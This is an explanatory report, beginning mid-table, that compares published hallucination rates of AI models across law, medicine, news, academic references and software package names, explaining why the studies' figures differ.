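| Law | 34%, 36% | 45%, 33% |
| Research papers | 75%, 53% | 84%, 30% |
| Medical guidelines | 74%, 49% | 86%, 29% |
| Programming | 32%, 16% | 26%, 29% |
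| Average | 54%, 38% | 60%, 30% |

When the test appeared in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of any configuration. Search lowered its rate far more than extra reasoning did. On legal questions, its rate was about 45% at both low and high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2's rate in law and Claude's in programming rose slightly with search, though the increases were small enough to be chance.

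These percentages are not shares of false statements, because the rules are strict. In law, a claim fails if its citation gives the wrong year or its source supports only part of it. A true statement attached to the wrong case would fail too. The questions are also deliberately difficult, and half of the research questions come from papers with 30 or fewer citations.

### A real source that does not support the claim

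For the research questions, Fan and colleagues give figures that let us separate citation failures from real sources that don't support the claim. The last column below is the total minus the citation failures.

| Model | All hallucinated claims | Source missing or wrongly cited | Real source, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 75% | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 53% | 6% | 46% |
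| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 84% | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30% | 7% | 23% |

Web search eliminated most of the bad citations for both GPT-5.2 and Claude, which accounts for almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement. The share of claims that cited a real paper for something it didn't support hardly changed for GPT-5.2 but halved for Claude.

The difference may be due more to which sources the models used than to how well they read them. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 often cited papers anyway, presumably based on an abstract or a search extract. Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages, which are easier to open and check. Fan and colleagues think this difference in sources likely explains the gap. If so, a better tool for opening files would prevent some of GPT-5.2's errors.

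This kind of failure is harder for readers to notice than an invented source. Someone who clicks the link will find a real paper on the right subject, and may have to read most of it to discover that it doesn't contain the claim.

### Errors over a conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first answer to the third, partly because models repeated their own incorrect references. But on research questions without search, Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of the 256 incorrect references in its first answers, so copying can't explain much of the rise for a model like Claude. A later answer can also build on an earlier mistake without repeating the reference. The questions may get harder too, because the model playing the user has instructions to ask something specific that builds on the earlier conversation.

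In programming, by contrast, errors became less common as conversations went on. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which left less room to make things up.

### Which errors retrieval can fix

Retrieval is most useful for facts that are real but obscure. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers that were either little-known or invented. Models tended to abstain when the work was invented but guess when it was real, as when asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6" by the artist Abir Karmakar. Fan and colleagues suggest that models have seen traces of the real works in training, which makes them more likely to guess. With web search, a model can look up the answer on the gallery's own page instead.

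A model with web search still has to find the right page. Some questions in the FACTS search test describe their subject instead of naming it, for example by asking for the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse" instead of John Lennon. When Cheng and colleagues first tried such questions on the Gemini models then available, accuracy was 30% without search and only 38% with it. Models have since become much better at this. About half the questions in the finished test are of this kind, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 84% of the whole test correctly, averaging 3.4 searches per question. Grok 4 Fast searched more often, averaging 4.7 searches, but scored 67%.

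Web search can correct a model's outdated answers, such as that Tokyo hosted the latest Olympics, but it can also introduce errors from unreliable pages. Neither Vectara's leaderboard nor the FACTS document test would penalise a model for repeating those errors, because both treat the supplied text as true. A good score on either is therefore only limited evidence that a news assistant will be accurate, since it also has to choose reliable sources.

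Models still misread documents and add unsupported claims even when they have the right text. Legal research tools make these errors in practice, as did the systems that Das and colleagues tested on data protection law. Telling the model to stay within the text doesn't prevent them. Both Vectara and the FACTS team give that instruction, and the best of the 15 models in the FACTS document test still failed on 26% of the requests, according to the test's judges.

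## How do error rates differ in law, medicine and news?

Published error rates for law, medicine and news range from about 1.5% to 88%. The lower figure is the share of sentences in machine-written clinical notes that doctors judged to be hallucinated. The higher is the share of questions about US court cases that Llama 2, a model from 2023, answered falsely. These studies differ in task, unit counted and model as well as field. When researchers test the same models in several fields, the gaps are usually much smaller, and giving the models a search tool can reverse them.

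### Legal work from supplied documents

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers, has built a test in which models do legal work from a set of files. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives results for 120 unpublished tasks, five in each of 24 practice areas. In a published example, the model receives contracts and an internal memo from a company up for sale. The model must report on the clauses that apply if the company changes owner or transfers a contract.

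Three judge models from different developers grade the work against a list of criteria, and a further check compares it with the files. A single "material" hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of judge models that marked every criterion as met. The table shows six of the 15 highest-ranked results in early December 2026.

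| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2, maximum | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full, maximum | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

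OpenAI's Astra for Law has the best score, at only 20.8%, but hallucinations account for few of the points it lost. It produced about four material hallucinations across all 120 tasks. It lost nearly all its points by missing criteria, because each task requires meeting every criterion and it met 94% of them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the top 15, but its work contained about 200 material hallucinations, and it ranked tenth.

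One long report can contain several hallucinations, so the last column does not show how many pieces of work were flawed. But counts can differ greatly between models on identical tasks. Muse Spark's count is roughly fifty times that of Astra for Law.

### Legal research

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from the first half of 2026 on 413 questions about US law, which required them to find the relevant law before applying it. Practising attorneys wrote the questions, the reference answers and an average of nine grading criteria per question. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion and its links led to the authorities it cited.

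Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct, and GPT-5.4-mini did worst, with 12.6%. With partial credit, the two models earned 85% and 68% of the available points. The judge model, GPT-5.4, agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87% of individual criteria, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83%.

The 42.9% pass rate does not give a hallucination rate, because an answer can fail by leaving out a necessary statute without saying anything false. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because a link was invalid or led to something else. This figure counts only failures due to bad citations alone, so it excludes answers that also missed a criterion.

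Das and colleagues, whose results for questions on EU data protection law appear above, also tested their eight retrieval systems on 168 questions in French about a national civil code. GPT-5 with keyword search gave flawed answers to 8% of these questions, compared with 20% on data protection. Llama 3.1 8B with the same search method did worse on civil law, with 46% of answers flawed compared with 30% on data protection. GPT-5's share of flawed claims was about the same in both areas, but its civil law answers contained fewer than half as many claims. Llama's share of flawed claims was almost four times as high on civil law, possibly because the small model handles French less well.

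Many of the flawed answers contained claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. When GPT-5 searched by meaning on data protection, 36% of its answers had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, but only 5% had a contradicted one. The civil-law figures can't be compared this way because, for several systems, the published rate for contradictions alone is higher than the rate for both kinds together, which is impossible under the definitions.

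### Invented case citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, kept the task fixed and changed only the model. They gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each of which had been the default for free users. They then looked up more than 8,000 case citations in two legal databases. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. For example, "995 F.2d 348" is a real reference, but a model attached it to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" when it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

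| Model | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% |

GPT-5.1 has a far lower error rate than GPT-3.5 but a higher one than GPT-4o, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The models' choice of cases may partly explain this. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, while GPT-4o cited a wider and less famous set. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so readers have more to check even when the error rate stays the same.

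These rates are minimums, because a citation to a real case passes the test even if the decision does not contain the point it is cited for. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit described in the paper, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on what a plaintiff must prove about defamatory words, but the decision contains nothing on that subject.

Software can find many of these errors, but it raises many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 model-written statements of what courts had decided. GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the errors. Its F1 score was 55 out of 100, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. It was weakest on wrong page numbers, finding 53% of them.

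Models also invent some kinds of legal authority far more often than others. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and court precedent that models mentioned in written exam answers. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, hallucinated 67% of the precedents but only 15% of the laws. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' account, in which models make more errors on facts that training data seldom repeats, since many more documents are likely to quote a statute than an ordinary judgment. When the researchers added the text of the law to the prompt, Claude 3 Opus's combined hallucination rate for laws and precedents fell from 18% to 5%.

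### The older legal studies

Two studies of older models are still the usual sources for legal hallucination rates. In one, from 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models to answer questions about US federal court cases from memory. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the resulting hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. In one task, the models had to state what a court had decided, given only the case's reference and year. Dahl and colleagues labelled those answers by comparing two from the same model rather than reading the case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson later checked 300 of the answers by hand and found only 42 free of hallucination.

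In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. They asked about 200 questions and graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, though the companies had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

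GPT-4 has a rate of 58% in one study and 43% in the other, although both concern US law. The studies used different questions, grading rules and versions of the model. Neither figure applies to the models lawyers use in late 2026, but lawyers still get into trouble by trusting research tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October 2026 case in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

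### Why a count of court cases is not a rate

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, became the best-known case of invented citations. Lawyers in the case had used ChatGPT for research, and their submission cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

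Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar who teaches in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of such cases. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. According to Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a case normally qualifies only if a court, and not just an opponent, has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material.

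The total does not give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. If lawyers used AI twice as often and it invented half as many citations per filing, the count might not change. The count also depends on whether a judge or opponent notices the error, whether the court mentions it in a decision, and whether Charlotin finds that decision. US cases are overrepresented partly because American court records are easier to search. A filing with one false citation counts the same as one with twenty.

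Even the trend is hard to interpret, because older cases continue to enter the database. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. But the database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, and if the second-quarter cases were spread evenly, it now contains about 1,630 from before that date. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

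By Robert's figures, 2026 has produced more cases than all earlier years combined, though each quarter has had fewer than the one before. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a tracker's total of 2,203 as evidence that the cases keep growing, but a running total rises even when new cases are becoming less frequent.

The database also doesn't show who makes the most errors. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) puts 64% of his British entries in a category for people and companies without a lawyer, and 18% in one for lawyers. He warns that these shares don't establish how the groups' error rates compare. His collection includes suspected and disputed cases, so its total of 100 can't be compared with Charlotin's British count.

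### Clinical notes and planted details in medicine

Asgari and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) studied models that turn consultation transcripts into clinical notes. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences from the notes against the transcripts and found that 1.47% were hallucinated. They classed 44% of those as major, meaning that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

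Omissions need a separate rate because a note can be dangerously incomplete without containing anything false. In the same study, the notes left out relevant content from 3.45% of the transcript sentences, and doctors classed 17% of those omissions as major. The hallucination rate of 1.47% is instead a share of the sentences in the notes, and it is low partly because it is counted per sentence. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

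Rates are much higher when the prompt contains a falsehood. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Communications Medicine*, wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Telling the models to use only clinically validated information and acknowledge uncertainty lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

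These percentages do not predict how often a medical AI assistant errs in ordinary use, because a doctor would rarely type in a disease that doesn't exist. They come closer to measuring how readily a model challenges a mistaken user. The difference between 1.47% and 66% is weak evidence about medicine, because one study counted sentences in notes based on real content and the other counted whole answers to prompts designed to mislead.

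Legal questions can also contain a false premise, which the system should reject. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on manually written questions of this kind. Only 13 of the 317 questions in their main set were of this kind, so its overall rates mostly describe how the systems handle questions with sound premises.

### Sourcing and factual errors in news

The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They relied on their own knowledge of the news and on the sources the assistants cited.

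They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. News reports often quoted that figure as an error rate, but it combines several kinds of fault:

- 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing citation or a source that did not support the claim.
- 20% had major problems of accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

The two shares add up to more than 45%, so some answers had both faults. The accuracy figure is the closest to a hallucination rate, but it includes outdated answers, which may not count as hallucinations, depending on the definition. ChatGPT, for instance, still named Francis as pope after his death in April 2025.

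Sourcing also explains most of the difference between the assistants. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other three. It had serious sourcing problems in 72%, while each of the others stayed below 25%. The 76% includes answers with sourcing problems, so it is much higher than the share of false answers.

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, with 100 questions about the news, and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors such as wrong dates or numbers. In the BBC's part of the 2025 study, 37% of answers had significant problems. This suggests that the assistants improved in about six months, though the questions were not identical.

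### The same models in several fields

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three models with web search on 2,177 questions in 32 fields. They collected 168,021 links that the models cited and checked whether each one worked. The table shows the share of dead links.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
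|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 4.2% | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 5.3% | 7.1% | 17.4% |

With the three models combined, the share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, with journalism near the lower end. The rate varied about twofold across fields, roughly as much as it did across models. Medicine was Claude's worst field, but GPT-5.1 did slightly better there than its average. Dead links are only a rough measure of hallucination, since some lead to real pages that have gone offline, and a working link may still not support the claim.

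HalluHard comes closer to measuring false claims. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated almost twice as often on medical guidelines as on law, but with search it did slightly better on medicine than on law. Medicine seemed harder largely because the model had to work from memory.

Error rates can also differ widely within a field, so a single rate for law would hide differences between tasks. On average, the models that Drozdov and colleagues tested gave fully correct answers to 44% of questions about health law but only 15% about family law. They got 20% of questions right when they had to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, compared with 30% of other questions.

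Taking away the search tools had a larger effect, lowering the average share of fully correct answers by 22.5 percentage points, to about 5%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and every model with tools did better than every model without them. These figures measure fully correct answers, not hallucinations, but the models, questions and grading were the same with and without the tools.

The age of the model can matter as much. On a fixed set of legal prompts, the share of invented citations fell by a factor of about twenty from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then rose fivefold by GPT-5.1. Prompts also have a clear effect, as the extra instruction in Omar's study shows. Even with that instruction, though, the best model repeated invented medical details in almost a quarter of cases.

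The published error rates range from 1.5% to 88%. A change of field alone typically changes the rate by a factor of about two, so most of that range must come from differences in the task, the material the model was given, how researchers counted errors, and the model itself. No study varies field, task, prompt and model together, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. The published rates are therefore not a sound basis for ranking law, medicine and news by how often AI makes errors in them.

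## Do newer models still invent references?

In 2023, more than half of the references that GPT-3.5 put into short literature reviews did not exist. In 2026, two Stanford researchers gave the same task to leading models, which rarely invented references. Other recent tests found much worse results. In one, open models from 2026 produced about five times as many fake references per answer as models from 2025, mainly because they cited far more sources.

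References suit this kind of comparison because anyone with a search engine can look up the title, authors, journal and year to see whether the work exists. In practice the checking is less clear-cut, and studies disagree partly because they check references differently.

### The first counts

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tried to find all 636 references it produced. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. Many of these paired real researchers' names with made-up titles. The references to real works often contained errors too, such as wrong volume or page numbers.

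Later models still invented references, especially on less familiar subjects. Naser cites a 2025 experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. This again fits Kalai and colleagues' account of errors on rare facts.

### What the audits of 2026 counted

*GhostCite*, a 2026 study of 13 models in 40 fields, found the widest range of hallucination rates. They ran from 14% to 95%, according to Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*.

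Naser's own audit, from March 2026, covers ten small and mid-sized models from seven developers, all without web search. Most of its references came from prompts asking for at least eight papers on a topic, such as the seismic design of steel frames. A program looked up 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and scored each match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. References scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated, and Naser then repeated the count with a threshold of 65.

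| Model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 49% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 24% |

Across all ten models, the looser threshold cuts the hallucination rate from 42% to 17%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because when GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, it found 71. So more than half of the references that the strict rule counted as hallucinated were probably real works that the models had described imperfectly. Only about 2.5% of all references resembled nothing in the databases.

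The audit's averages also include prompts in which the model only had to pick papers from a supplied list, so the table probably understates how often these models hallucinated references when working from memory. Under the strict rule, they hallucinated 74% of their references when Naser asked for recent papers and 55% when he asked for seminal ones, compared with an average of 42%.

Under either threshold, GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, though the differences were smaller under the looser threshold. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini for the same prompts, so it may have left out the doubtful ones. Naser offers several guesses about why the newer Haiku did worse, including changes in its training data, but has no way to choose between them.

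Naser also concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, because none of the 3,030 control responses contained an invented reference. But the control prompts told the models not to cite papers, so the result mostly shows that the models can follow that instruction.

His most practical finding is that invented references tend to change from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek's three birthdays for Kalai did. The program could match 29% of the references that a model gave in only one of three attempts, and 89% of those it gave in at least two.

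### References that software cannot settle

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, use a third label, "unresolved", for references that partly match a real record. They put 144 questions to four models without search. Each question came in five versions:

- a plain request for a paragraph with five references;
- the same request, limited to papers from a certain period, typically the five years to 2025;
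- a request for a survey of the literature, with eight references;
- the plain request, with an instruction not to claim access to memorised training documents;
- all of these constraints together.

The models produced 17,443 references. The table shows the results for the plain request and for the one with a date limit.

| Model | Plain: confirmed, unresolved, fabricated | Date limit: confirmed, unresolved, fabricated |
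|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38%, 46%, 16% | 12%, 53%, 35% |
| GPT-4o | 24%, 48%, 28% | 2%, 53%, 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9%, 47%, 44% | 1%, 53%, 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7%, 56%, 37% | 1%, 60%, 39% |

Fewer than 3% of the models' references fell outside the date limit, but most could not be confirmed, so the reference list would look fine at a glance. The best result in any version was Claude Sonnet's on the literature survey, where the program confirmed 47.5% of the references.

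About half of the references were unresolved, so the fabrication rate depends on how many of those are invented. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of them by hand. They judged 16 invented and 4 real, and could not classify the other 15. If the same proportions held for all the unresolved references, Claude Sonnet's share of fabricated references on the plain request would be 37% instead of 16%.

Nearly all of Naser's borderline references were real, but most of those from Zhao and colleagues were not. This may be because the two programs compare titles differently. Naser's divides the number of words two titles share by the number of distinct words across both, so even a slightly reworded title loses points. The measure Zhao and colleagues use penalizes extra words less, so an invented title can get a middling score by sharing words with the title of an unrelated paper. Naser also relied on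 a language model to check the references, while Zhao and colleagues checked theirs themselves.

Audits published in 2026 also seldom test models released that year. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024. Such delays are normal. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model in those from 2026 was 531 days old when the study appeared online.

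### Conflicting evidence on the newest models

To find out how long published results about language models stay true, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. To test for invented references, they reused Walters and Wilder's prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, "though some models still do".

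Queen and Zou fit a trend across the models for each finding and call the finding "expired" if the effect has fallen to a fifth of its original size or less. By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, including the one about references. Another 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger. Models may still invent a fair number of references even though that finding has expired. If the effect is the share of references that are invented, a fifth of GPT-3.5's 55% is still 11%, and a single model can be well above the trend. Queen and Zou also classed the finding about hallucination in niche fields as weakened rather than expired.

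The contrary evidence comes from mathematics. For *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 14,056 research-level problems, most of them unsolved, to train models on. While checking what models wrote about these problems, they noticed many citations of works that did not exist. They then gave 90 of the problems to eight open models in four pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same developer. None of the models had internet access.

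One language model picked out everything in the text that looked like a reference, and a second, with web search, tried to find each work. The second model judged 3,492 of the 19,864 mentions to be fake, including a supposed paper by J. Winkelmann, "On the holomorphic equivalence of the Koras–Russell cubic".

| Older model to newer model | Mentions per problem | Fake mentions per problem | Share fake |
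|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 to V4-Pro | 4.9 to 57.8 | 0.5 to 11.6 | 10% to 20% |
| Kimi K2 to K2.6 | 1.9 to 60.0 | 0.1 to 8.3 | 5% to 14% |
| Qwen3 30B to Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 to 36.7 | 1.4 to 7.7 | 22% to 21% |
| Qwen3 235B to Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 to 32.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 22% to 15% |

These counts are of mentions in the models' reasoning traces, the long working-out that precedes an answer. A user may never read the trace, and a model that returns to the same paper several times adds several mentions, so the counts overstate how many different invented works a reader would see in the finished answer.

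Son and colleagues hypothesize that newer models learned to cite sources when they were trained with search tools, because that training rewarded them for supporting claims with sources. Without a search tool, the models may keep citing but invent references they would otherwise have looked up. This is plausible, but the models in each pair also differ in size, data and training method.

### Share invented and number invented

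DeepSeek's V4-Pro mentioned about twelve times as many works as R1 and the share that were fake doubled, so it produced about 23 times as many fake references. In the larger Qwen pair, the share of fakes fell by a third, but the newer model cited so many more works that the number of fakes rose slightly.

Across the four pairs combined, the newer models produced five times as many fake references per problem, but the share that was fake fell slightly, from about 19% to 17%. The older models' share is high mainly because Qwen3 235B supplied most of their mentions. Whether the newer models look better or worse therefore depends on which measure is used.

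Rao and colleagues found similar differences in web links. They also tested deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, held no copy of it. The last column is the product of the other two.

| System | Links per report | Links likely invented | Invented links per report |
|---|---|---|---|
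| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113 | 13.3% | about 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary search | 16 | 4.8% | about 0.8 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 3.5% | about 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary search | 4 | 8.8% | about 0.3 |

OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than GPT-4o did, but it gave readers more invented links in total. The share matters to someone deciding whether to trust one reference, while the total matters to an editor who has to remove every fake from a report.

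### What explains the conflict

Different denominators explain only part of the difference between the results of the Stanford retest and the mathematics study. Even as a share of references, a fifth of DeepSeek V4-Pro's were fake, which is hard to call rare.

The choice of model probably matters too. Queen and Zou's two good examples are commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while all the models in the mathematics study are open. On plain requests, Zhao and colleagues' program confirmed far more references from the two commercial models than from the two open ones, although the open models were also very small. Naser found almost no difference between the averages for open and closed models, and the best and worst of his ten were both closed. Whether a model's weights are public is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how often it invents references.

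Search access has a large effect. In the HalluHard test, web search eliminated most of the missing or wrongly cited sources for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which still cited badly on difficult questions without it. If the newest models in the Stanford retest could search, that might account for much of their success. If they could not, they must either recall references better or leave out doubtful ones more often.

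Prompts may matter as much. Walters and Wilder asked for short reviews on a broad range of topics, and a model can fill such a review with famous papers. An unsolved problem in algebraic geometry has a small literature, and the training data may mention much of it only once. Instructions also make a difference when the problems are the same. Son and colleagues gave an older Qwen model 500 of their problems, with and without a prompt telling it to attempt a solution and point out any steps it could not complete. With the prompt, the share of responses with fabricated citations fell from 38% to 7%.

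The results are compatible because the prompts used in 2023 have become easy for leading models, as did the short news articles on Vectara's first leaderboard, while requests for obscure or very recent work remain hard. Nobody has yet tested the newest commercial models and the open models on the same mathematics problems with search on and off, which would separate these causes.

### Real papers with wrong details

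As models invent whole references less often, errors in the details of real ones matter more. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers, and asked for a complete entry for each one in BibTeX, a standard format for references. All three models could search the web.

The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries had no mistakes. Most of the faulty fields were missing. Just 1.8% of all fields contained fabricated content, most often page numbers. Because the prompt named a real paper, the test can't measure how often a model would invent a paper.

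The share of correct fields fell from 93% for highly cited papers to 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that search did not fully make up for gaps in memory. For authors, the scoring only required the first author's surname to be right. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, the share of correct author fields dropped from 91% to 80%.

Models can repair many such errors if they have a tool that fetches the publisher's record. With this tool, the share of entries with no errors rose to 78%. Rao and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they let three models test their links before answering. Dead links fell below 1% for each model.

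### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references get past reviewers. Naser cites audits of conference proceedings that found them in papers several experts had read. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, a 2026 study by Ansari examined invented references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that every one had errors in several bibliographic fields. Reviewers catch some, and a paper submitted to another conference, ICLR, was withdrawn after they spotted AI-generated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a post on preLights, a site that highlights new preprints, points to large-scale evidence of invented citations.

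Invented references are harder to count in published papers than in a chatbot's answers, because nearly all the references in papers are real. A program can look up every reference in a database, but it often fails to find real papers. When Rao and Callison-Burch collected correct records for their test, their tool returned no usable record for 16% of the versions of real papers they looked for, mostly medical articles behind paywalls.

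Suppose one reference in 1,000 is invented and a much better program misses only 2% of the real ones. Among 100,000 references, it would flag the 100 fakes and about 2,000 real works, so about 95% of the flagged references would be real. Researchers have to check the flagged references by hand, or run the same program on papers from before ChatGPT and subtract the rate it finds in them. The pre-ChatGPT rate also includes ordinary human mistakes, such as a garbled title copied from another paper's reference list.

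The rate also depends on whether you count references or papers. If one reference in 1,000 is invented and the fakes are spread evenly, about 4% of papers with 40 references contain at least one. If a few careless authors account for most of the fakes, the share of affected papers is much lower.

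## How often do code, image descriptions and transcripts contain invented content?

Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they named in code. In 2023, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper added invented text to about 1% of its transcripts of recorded interviews, but it produces text for most recordings without speech. Published rates for image descriptions range from a few percent to almost half, partly because longer descriptions contain more errors.

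Graders check each kind of output against a different reference. A package name in code has to appear in a package registry, the public catalogue from which programmers install packages, and a function has to appear in the package's documentation. Graders check image descriptions against the image and transcripts against the recording. Registries and recordings are complete, unlike a news article, so a grader can count additions as false and not merely unsupported. For example, a sentence that nobody speaks on the recording does not belong in the transcript.

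### Invented package names

Packages are bundles of ready-made code. Python programmers mostly install them from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in these two languages. Because code does not always name the packages it needs, they also asked each model which packages to install. They then looked up every name in the registries' lists from January 2024.

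Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.6%.

Invented package names are a security risk because an attacker can register one and upload malicious code under it. The code then runs on the computer of anyone who installs the package on the model's suggestion. Once the name is registered, looking it up no longer reveals the error, because the package exists.

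Attackers benefit when a model invents the same package name repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Naser found that invented academic references tend to change from one attempt to the next, so asking again is a weaker check on package names than on references.

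### The retest on models of 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
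| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response, mainly because it returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts.

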